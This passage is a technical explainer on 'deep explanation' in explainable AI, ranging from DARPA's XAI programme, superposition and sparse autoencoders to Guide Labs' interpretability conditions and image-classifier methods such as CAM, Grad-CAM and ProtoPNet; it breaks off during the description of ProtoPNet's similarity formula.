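# Deep explanation: changing a neural network to make its representations explainable, and how far such changes carry across architectures

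## What deep explanation means, and the parts of a network it changes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. A person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network labelled a photograph "woodpecker". Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that works on this problem. Much of the field uses post-hoc explanation, in which researchers take a finished network and explain its outputs without changing how it computes. In deep explanation, researchers instead change the network's layers, its training or the quantity that training minimises, so that it learns features people can understand.

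The term "deep explanation" comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. In August 2016, DARPA invited proposals for a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and suggested deep explanation as one of three possible strategies.

### The definition and the two other strategies

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), defines deep explanation as altered or hybrid forms of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) that "learn more explainable features, explainable representations, or explanation generation facilities". A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a red spot on a bird's crown. A representation is the whole list of numbers, called activations, that a layer produces for one input.

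"Explanation generation facilities" are rather different. DARPA had in mind a second network that generates a sentence of explanation, much as a captioning network describes a picture, and it accepted that this second network might never identify the features of the original. A fluent explanation could therefore leave the original network as opaque as before. A day after the call, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), gave prospective applicants a shorter definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which omits explanation generation and describes only modified deep learning that learns explainable features. The shorter definition is more useful because it separates methods that change a network from methods that only produce explanations of it. DARPA's wording blurs that distinction, and so do its examples, one of which is a technique for visualising the layers of an already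 trained network. Gunning and Aha (2019) kept the longer definition almost unchanged in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

DARPA also named seven design choices that an engineer might make differently for the sake of explainability. It left them as a bare list. For a network that identifies birds, they could look like this:

- Training data: photographs with labels for beak shape and wing colour as well as species.
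- Initial conditions: starting weights from a network that already recognises parts of birds.
- Layers: an extra layer, just before the output, with one unit for each named body part.
- Loss function, the number that training pushes down: an added penalty when a unit responds at scattered places in the image instead of one.
- Regularisation, a penalty on needlessly complicated weights: a charge on the size of every weight, which drives many to zero and leaves fewer connections to trace.
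- Optimisation technique, the rule for updating weights: an update that resets all but the largest weights to zero after each step.
- Training sequence: body parts first, then species on top of them.

Gunning and Aha's list is the same except that initial conditions have dropped out.

The programme's two other strategies leave deep networks unmodified. The "interpretable models" strategy uses techniques that learn more structured models from the start, such as a Bayesian rule list, which is a short chain of if-then rules that an algorithm extracts from data. An engineer would replace the bird network with rules like "if the crown has a red spot and the back is black and white, then downy woodpecker". In the "model induction" strategy, the engineer keeps the network and, without examining its internals, feeds it many inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that approximates its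 behaviour. DARPA's example was the explanation system that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. DARPA saw a tension between explainability and accuracy, so all three strategies aimed for better explanations with little loss of accuracy.

DARPA observed that model induction could apply to almost any use of machine learning, which makes sense because it needs only inputs and outputs. Deep explanation isn't guaranteed to apply as widely. For example, a new penalty on a layer requires the network to have a layer of that kind. The method may still work on more than one architecture (the kinds of layers a network has and how they connect), but someone has to test whether it does.

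### What the programme built and found

Gunning had expected eight to twelve development teams, each with $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA ended up with eleven, plus a twelfth team that studied the psychology of explanation, and work began in May 2017. The teams worked on problems in data analytics, where a system picks out items of interest in images, video or text for an analyst, and in autonomy, where a system controls a simulated vehicle or plays a strategy game.

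By that November, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed four approaches to deep explanation and six teams that used them. Attention mechanisms weight some parts of the input more than others, and so offer a record of which parts counted. In the modular approach, an engineer assembles a network from small networks with nameable tasks. Feature identification attaches names to units inside the network. The fourth approach, "learn to explain", is the sentence-writing approach.

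Gunning and Aha describe the first-year results of these plans. A team under Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, aligned individual neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could turn its activations into a statement that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with modular networks and trained additional networks to explain existing ones. SRI International used attention, along with image-generating networks whose decoders mapped what they had learned onto recognisable parts such as human poses. Oregon State University trained a small explanation network for each decision network in a game-playing agent. The explanation network reduced the decision to a few features, which were not readable until experts attached descriptions to them.

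Several of these systems mix deep explanation with post-hoc explanation, and the other teams' work was even further from deep explanation. The University of Texas at Dallas built probabilistic logic models, and Rutgers University explained a model by choosing the training examples that would best teach a person what the model had inferred.

The programme ended in 2021. That year Turek, its manager at the time, summarised in *Explainable AI (XAI)* the results of user studies with 12,700 participants. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting one could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong, and in unusual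 cases.

Turek also reported gains in accuracy. Berkeley's "guided zoom" compares the image regions behind a prediction with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the prediction if the two disagree. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This is a useful result for explanation techniques, but guided zoom works on the network's outputs and does not make its features more readable. Turek's conclusions are about users. They include no ranking of the three strategies and nothing about moving a method from one architecture to another, so the programme provided little evidence about such transfers.

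### The parts of a convolutional network

When DARPA issued its call, most image classifiers were convolutional networks. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them at each position, and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column gives a large sum where a bright area meets a dark area to its right, and a sum near zero on a plain surface.

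The sums for all positions form a grid called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. The layer then applies a nonlinearity to every entry, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer's filters run over this stack of maps instead of the image, so they can respond to combinations of patterns that earlier filters detected. Gunning showed the standard picture of the result, with simple shapes in the first layer, more complex structures in the next and abstract concepts near the output.

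Pooling makes the maps smaller. Max pooling, for example, keeps the largest number in each two-by-two block, which halves the height and width. Near the output, many networks average each map down to a single number. This is convenient for classification, but it makes the network harder to explain because the average discards where a filter responded and keeps only how strongly.

Batch normalisation keeps the entries of feature maps in a sensible range during training. For each feature map, the network computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch of training images and replaces every entry x by γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned weights. After training, the network uses stored averages for μ and σ, so the operation is a fixed multiplication and addition for each map.

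### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, process a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and in images it is usually a small square patch. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, that runs through the entire network. Layers add to this vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

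Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, a language model's attention layer computes weights that sum to one over that token and the ones before it. It then adds information from all of them to the token's vector, mixed in those proportions. In "the woodpecker stopped because it was tired", attention can move information about the woodpecker to the position of "it".

Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the token's current vector. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A researcher can therefore study a neuron by collecting the inputs that give it a high activation, or by working out what its fixed vector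 does to the model's output. The two methods can give different impressions of the same neuron.

Most transformers rescale each token's vector with LayerNorm before each attention or MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Without the learned weights, the vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Batch normalisation uses similar arithmetic, but in a trained network it applies the same fixed scaling to every image, whereas LayerNorm computes a new scaling for every token. The effect of one neuron's contribution therefore depends on everything else in the vector.

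### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

If each neuron represented one feature, a person could label every neuron and understand the network by reading the labels. Some neurons do work that way, such as those researchers have found in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes a famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

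The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as whatever people can understand in the input. They hesitated because a network might learn to detect something real that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure. They leaned towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably give their own neuron, but admitted that this was slightly circular. A separate word, "concept", is useful for a feature with a description that people recognise.

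Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons if features share neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations may be positive or negative can represent three features, cat, car and candle, as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Cat is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and candle is (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the activations. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, sums the products and applies a ReLU.

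| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat, read back | Car, read back | Candle, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Candle | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly as long as only one feature is present. With a cat in the picture, the raw readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If a cat and a car appear together, each is read at half strength, and if all three features appear, every reading is zero. Whether the scheme is worth using therefore depends on how often features coincide. If the features appear independently, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of 10,000 when each appears in 1% of inputs, and in half of all inputs when each appears in half of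 them.

Neither neuron has a sensible label, although the network keeps the three features quite distinct. Neuron 1's activation changes for all three features, while neuron 2's goes up for cars and down for candles.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this sort and saw the arrangement emerge. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always present represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it represented four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room for this, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of what they found in small networks carried over to real ones.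 The field has since grown more confident, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that neural networks do encode features in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders, and a dispute about whether neurons need them

If features share neurons, a researcher needs some way to pull them apart. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a trained model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. An encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list f = ReLU(Ex + b), with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original from that list, as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

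‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … ).

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, which favours reconstructing each x from few features, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. For the cats, cars and candles above, a dictionary of three directions would be enough, and the activations (−0.5, 0.87) would be represented by the "car" feature alone. In a more realistic case, Anthropic researchers in 2023 decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features.

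A sparse autoencoder is a post-hoc explanation method. It leaves the original model unchanged and gives researchers an approximation of it to study instead. The goal of deep explanation is to make that approximation unnecessary by training a model whose own units are readable.

In late 2026 several researchers argued that ordinary models may be closer to this than the field had assumed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find the original evidence for superposition in image models, now considers superposition the wrong explanation there. InceptionV1, the model he had studied, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that exaggerated the disorder. He found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret when the model had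 the same size and training data but included architectural improvements that engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. This amounts to accidental deep explanation, because the changes to the layers made the features more readable even though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He notes that the exact figure depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

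Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but not by its output, because in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

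Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They base their case for neurons on strong activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same allowance for extra loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, someone tracing how a large model handles a single word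 would have a great many labels to read.

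## When a changed network counts as explainable

A method succeeds as deep explanation if it changes how a network represents its inputs and makes the network easier to explain. For several popular techniques, it is hard to tell whether the network has changed at all. Researchers also use very different standards for calling the result explainable.

### Which methods change the network

Most methods add something to a network, such as an extra layer or a second network that describes the original. The addition can affect the output either because the output passes through it or because training alters the original network's weights. If neither happens, the method is post-hoc explanation, however detailed its descriptions are.

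| Method | Does the output pass through the added part? | Does training change the original network? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder attached to a frozen model | No | No |
| The same autoencoder spliced into the model | Yes | No |
| Spliced autoencoder, with the model finetuned around it | Yes | Yes |
| Second network that describes a frozen model's activations | No | No |
| Explanation writer trained together with the model | Usually not | Yes |
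| New layer inserted into a trained model, followed by finetuning | Yes | Usually |

An attached sparse autoencoder receives only a copy of one layer's activations, so deleting it would leave every output the same.

Splicing means that the next layer receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original vector. This changes the representation that produces the output, although no weight has changed. It also makes the model worse, because the reconstruction is imperfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this damage the splice cost and measures it as the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. Cross-entropy is usually measured in nats, and a rise of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the right word about 10% less probability than before. *Low-Rank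 Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 with a spliced autoencoder performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Chen and colleagues recovered some of the lost predictive performance by finetuning the model around the autoencoder. They froze the autoencoder and the original weights, added small trainable corrections to the weight matrices, and trained these to restore the predictions the model had made without the autoencoder. In Google's Gemma 2 models, this closed 30–55% of the gap between performance with and without the autoencoder after training on just 15 million tokens. They adapted only the layers after the autoencoder in these experiments, so the features stayed exactly as readable as before, while the later layers became better at using them.

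A second network can explain a model without changing it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together at the AI company Anthropic. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the text back into a vector. The reward is higher the closer the new vector is to the original. The model under study stays fixed, so this is post-hoc explanation.

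Training an explanation generator together with the model influences what the model learns, as Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. But Camburu found that such a model could still generate contradictory explanations, such as "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no ..." for the same picture. Either the explanations misdescribed the model's decision process or the process was flawed. Lei and colleagues (2016) tie the explanation more closely to the prediction by having one part of the network select a few words of the input and another part make its prediction from those words alone.

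Researchers can also change a representation by training the network with a part they later remove. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) attached small linear classifiers to a layer of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The classifiers predicted from the layer's activations which of a chosen set of words appeared in the text, and the model's output did not pass through them. Training minimised the usual language-modelling loss plus a multiple of the classifiers' loss, so the model had to keep this information easy to extract. Afterwards, freshly trained classifiers ranked a text containing a given word above one without it in 95–100% of comparisons, up from 77–80% for a model without this training. In the version with the smallest increase, language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01 nats.

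Finetuning a trained model with a new layer is the clearest case of deep explanation in the table. However, if engineers freeze the backbone, the main body of the network, only the new layer's representations are new. If they leave a path around the layer, the explanation doesn't cover the part of the output that takes that path. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also expect weaker guarantees from finetuning than from training with the layer from the start, because finetuning rearranges representations that have already formed.

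### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B around a layer of concepts. They propose the most explicit standard so far for what they call inherent interpretability. It applies to attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input or each concept contributed to an output. In their terms, a concept has two halves: a variable that the network computes with, and a description for people. A network is inherently interpretable if its training procedure ensures five conditions:

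- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the scores predict how much the output will change if someone edits a variable. The difference between the predicted and the observed change must be no more than a tolerance ξ, and the prediction has to come from the scores alone, before anyone runs the edited network.
- Validity: the edits are of a kind that the network was trained on.
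- Interpretation: each description accurately tells people what its variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, which means the explanation is right about how a variable affects the output. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means the explanation's words accurately describe the variables and the variables matter enough to describe.

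Suppose a language model is continuing the sentence "The drumming came from a". It gives every candidate word a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. The concept "birds" contributes 2.0 to the logit for "woodpecker", the concept "music" contributes −0.5, and a residual that no concept explains adds 0.3, for a total of 1.8.

Removing "birds" should lower the logit by 2.0, to −0.2. "Woodpecker" would then be about 7.4 times less likely relative to any word whose logit stayed the same. Its probability relative to "sparrow" might not change, since "sparrow" presumably depends on the same concept.

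This prediction is exact if the model's last step is linear. In Guide Labs' design, the final vector is the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activation, plus the residual. A word's logit is the dot product of this final vector with the word's weights. This equals the sum of the dot products for each part, so the tolerance ξ can be zero. If nonlinear layers came after the concepts, agreement would have to be tested by experiment.

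Each condition could fail in its own way:

| Condition that fails | Logit after removing "birds" | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | Nothing |
| Nativeness | 1.8 | The score came from an attached autoencoder that the output does not depend on |
| Agreement | 0.9 | Later layers recovered part of the missing information from other activations |
| Validity | Could be anything | "Birds" was never fully absent in training, so the model is in an unfamiliar state |
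| Interpretation | −0.2 | The variable also encodes that the text is for children |
| Coverage | 1.6 | "Birds" contributed only 0.2 and "music" −0.05, while the residual contributed 1.65 |

Editing the network reveals failures of nativeness and agreement, because the logit ends up at the wrong value. It can't reveal a failure of interpretation, because the logit still falls by exactly 2.0 even when part of the fall has nothing to do with birds. Researchers call this problem concept leakage. Catching it requires checking the description against what the variable encodes.

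Validity is easiest to see with edits to the input. To find out how much the word "drumming" mattered, a researcher might replace its vector with zeros and measure the change in the logit. An ordinary language model has never received such a vector, so the change may be due more to the strange input than to the missing word. Guide Labs trained its model to fill in masked words, so the model learned to treat the mask as "no information here". An edit to a concept is valid if it keeps the activation within the range observed in practice or uses values sampled in training.

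High coverage on Guide Labs' measure means that the residual is small, but much of the prediction may still lack a description in words. The concept layer has a group of labeled concepts and a larger group that the model discovers. The measure adds up the contributions within each group, takes the absolute value of each total, and divides the sum of these two values by that sum plus the size of the residual. If "birds" and "music" both have labels, coverage is 1.5/1.8, or 83%. If "music" belongs to the discovered group instead, coverage is 2.5/2.8, or 89%. The score rises even though the explanation now contains a concept that nobody has described.

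### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition covers specified questions, and Madsen and colleagues state that it isn't a claim about every neuron or attention head. Their system addresses three questions: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts resemble the output. The last question is only about similarity, since a text can resemble the output without having caused it. In the woodpecker example, a user learns that "birds" added 2.0 to the logit, but not how dozens of layers worked out that the sentence was about birds.

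Madsen and colleagues tie each condition to a change in how they train the model. Without a layer that routes predictions through concepts, nobody could compute the contributions, so nativeness and agreement would fail. Validity for inputs depends on the masking. Interpretation requires both training text with concept labels and penalties that keep each variable close to its label. Other penalties keep the residual from dominating the prediction.

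The layer's design guarantees nativeness and agreement, but interpretation and coverage depend on how training turns out. The definition sets no values for ξ and ζ. A network with ζ = 0.1 would qualify even if 90% of each prediction went unexplained, so a claim to meet the standard means little unless it states both values.

To assess interpretation, Madsen and colleagues tested their concept labels on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in texts with a given concept and had to name the concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, labels written by a language model scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people and 2.08 for labels taken from nearby concepts.

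This is good evidence that the labels describe groups of texts, but much weaker evidence that a variable inside the network encodes what its label describes, because Guide Labs wrote the labels before training the network. To check the variables, the team had a language model rate how well each label matched the words its variable promotes.

### Looser standards

Many researchers judge an explanation by whether it contains enough information to reconstruct the network's activations. This is the usual test for sparse autoencoders, but Delisle and Tan show that it can be misleading. In many language models, a few enormous activations cause most of the variation to lie along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well even if it reproduces the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance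 outside that direction.

The features also varied between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from different starting weights, so two researchers could explain the same model with largely different features. Handling the dominant direction separately partly fixed this in the affected models, raising the share of top features that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

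Anthropic's written explanations are also tested by reconstruction, which leaves even more room for error there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Dingeto tested this on a model that writes explanations for Qwen-2.5-7B, altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Still, the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends much more on the general topic than on the details.

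Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the same pattern. For example, an explanation may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. But the explanations can still capture information the model uses. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of a half-finished poem and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

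Another standard is whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can extract a concept from the activations. Dingeto's training method is designed to meet this standard. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, so even a perfect probe does not establish nativeness or agreement.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path to the output, so that modifying them directly alters the result. This rules out probes and attached autoencoders, but it sets no minimum for the size of the effect. A "birds" component would pass even if removing it only lowered the logit from 1.8 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues also accept designs in which some information bypasses the concepts, which they describe as giving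 up some fidelity to gain capability.

The loosest standard in common use is that a person can find a plausible label for a neuron. Madsen and colleagues point out that a language model can write a fluent label for an incoherent group of documents, and that a person can approve a label without asking whether they would have come up with it themselves. Blinded ratings, in which the judges don't know which network a neuron came from, remove one source of bias. But even an accurate label may cover only half of what a neuron does. A label based on the inputs to Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would give little hint of its effect on the output. A label also doesn't show how much a neuron contributes, so a person could find a sensible label for every neuron they checked even if most of the network's output came from neurons they hadn't checked.

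## Image classifiers rebuilt to show which regions or parts they used

Labelling every neuron in a network takes a lot of work, and people often want to know only which part of a photograph led to an answer such as "woodpecker". Convolutional networks seem well suited to this because their feature maps keep the layout of the image. The difficulty arises after the last feature maps, and the earliest influential redesigns changed only that part of the network.

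### Class activation maps

In the early 2010s many image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGGnet, ended in fully connected layers. Every unit in such a layer can have its own weight for every entry of every feature map, and after several of them nobody can easily trace a class score back to a place in the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, gave these networks a much simpler ending:

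1. They cut the network off at a layer with fairly large feature maps, 14 by 14 entries in VGGnet and GoogLeNet and 13 by 13 in AlexNet.
2. They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters.
3. They averaged each of the 1,024 new feature maps down to a single number. This is global average pooling.
4. They computed the score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages.

They then finetuned the whole network on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

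Averaging still discards positions, but everything after the feature maps is now linear, so the order of the operations doesn't matter. Instead of averaging each map and then weighting the averages, one can weight the maps and average at the end. The weighted sum, before averaging, is the class activation map (CAM):

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here fₖ(x, y) is the entry of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ is the weight between that map and the class. The average of M over all positions equals the class score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias, a constant term, to zero, so every part of the score comes from a position.

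Suppose a tiny network has two 2×2 feature maps. Map 1 responds to red and map 2 to black-and-white stripes. The weights on maps 1 and 2 are 2 and 1 for the class "woodpecker", and −1 and 2 for "zebra".

| Position | Map 1 (red) | Map 2 (stripes) | CAM for "woodpecker" | CAM for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 9 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
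| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The network classifies the image using only the bottom row. The averages there are 1 and 1, so "woodpecker" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The map shows that the top right corner, where the red crown is, contributed 9 of the 12 points averaged to get this score. The same corner counted against "zebra". Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map.

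Zhou and colleagues describe the cost in accuracy as a drop of 1–2% in most cases. That is roughly right for top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is missing from the network's five best guesses. The cost is higher if only the best guess counts:

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
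| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt with two more convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

GoogLeNet lost accuracy even though the original network already avoided large fully connected layers. Most of the layers Zhou and colleagues removed from it were convolutional, and they removed these to get a map of 14 by 14 entries instead of 7 by 7. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from making the map sharper.

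The sharper map located objects better. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area in which the map exceeded 20% of its maximum, and compared it with boxes that people had drawn. Without training on boxes, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0%, against 49.3% for the original. With further tricks for choosing boxes, the error fell to 37.1% on the test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had a much lower error of 26.7%.

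Zhou and colleagues also tried pooling each map by its maximum instead of its average. Classification barely changed, but localisation got worse (45.3%). They suggest that this is because a maximum depends on a single strong spot, whereas an average rises with every part of the object that the filter detects, so training with averages favours maps that cover the whole object.

Class activation maps are a modest form of deep explanation. The map's values add up exactly to the score, so it meets Guide Labs' conditions of nativeness and agreement as far back as the last feature maps. But the method doesn't make the 1,024 features easier to understand. In the example, a person sees a bright top right corner and has to guess that redness was the reason.

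### Grad-CAM, which needs no rebuilding

A year later, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to draw similar maps for networks that nobody had rebuilt. CAM needs one weight for each feature map, and an ordinary network with several fully connected layers has no such weight. Grad-CAM substitutes a gradient, which measures how fast the class score S would rise if one entry of a feature map increased slightly. Averaging the gradients over all N positions of a map gives that map a weight:

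αₖ = (1/N) · Σ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y)

The heat map is then ReLU(α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …), where the ReLU removes positions that count against the class. If the network has the CAM ending, every gradient in map k equals wₖ/N, so the weights α are proportional to the weights w. Grad-CAM then reproduces the positive part of the class activation map up to a constant factor.

Grad-CAM left little reason to accept a less accurate classifier. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the unmodified VGG-16 had a top-1 classification error of 30.4%, against 33.4% for the CAM version. The two methods were about equally good at localisation, with Grad-CAM having the lower top-1 error (56.5% against 57.2%) and CAM the lower top-5 error (45.1% against 46.4%). Because Grad-CAM needs only a gradient and convolutional feature maps, it also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images, which have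 no place for CAM's pooling layer.

Grad-CAM lost the guarantee that the highlighted regions are the ones the network used. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traced the problem to the averaging of gradients. Suppose a network feeds its feature maps straight into one fully connected layer, with a separate weight for each position. One 2×2 map has the entry 2 in both top corners and 0 elsewhere. The weight is 3 for the top left corner, −1 for the top right and 0 for the rest, so the top left adds 6 to the score and the top right takes away 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights, which are the gradients here, to 0.5 and gives both top corners the same value, 1. A person would wrongly conclude that both corners supported the answer.

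Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each entry by its own gradient, which gives the correct 6 and −2. They proved that in any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score. Many modern networks have this design and need no retraining to use HiResCAM, but the proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

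The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of its input. Most CAM-based methods still gave positive scores to areas there. A heat map that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence about what a network used, unless the architecture makes the map exact.

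### ProtoPNet: classification by comparison with training photographs

A heat map can show that the network relied on a bird's head without showing which features of the head mattered. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations more like those of a birdwatcher, who might say that this head looks like a red-bellied woodpecker's. Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, makes such comparisons part of the computation.

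ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an existing network. These turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, and Chen and colleagues treat each vector as the representation of a patch of the image. ProtoPNet also has a set of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The main experiment used ten for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all.

The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 patch vectors, and turns it into a similarity score:

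similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

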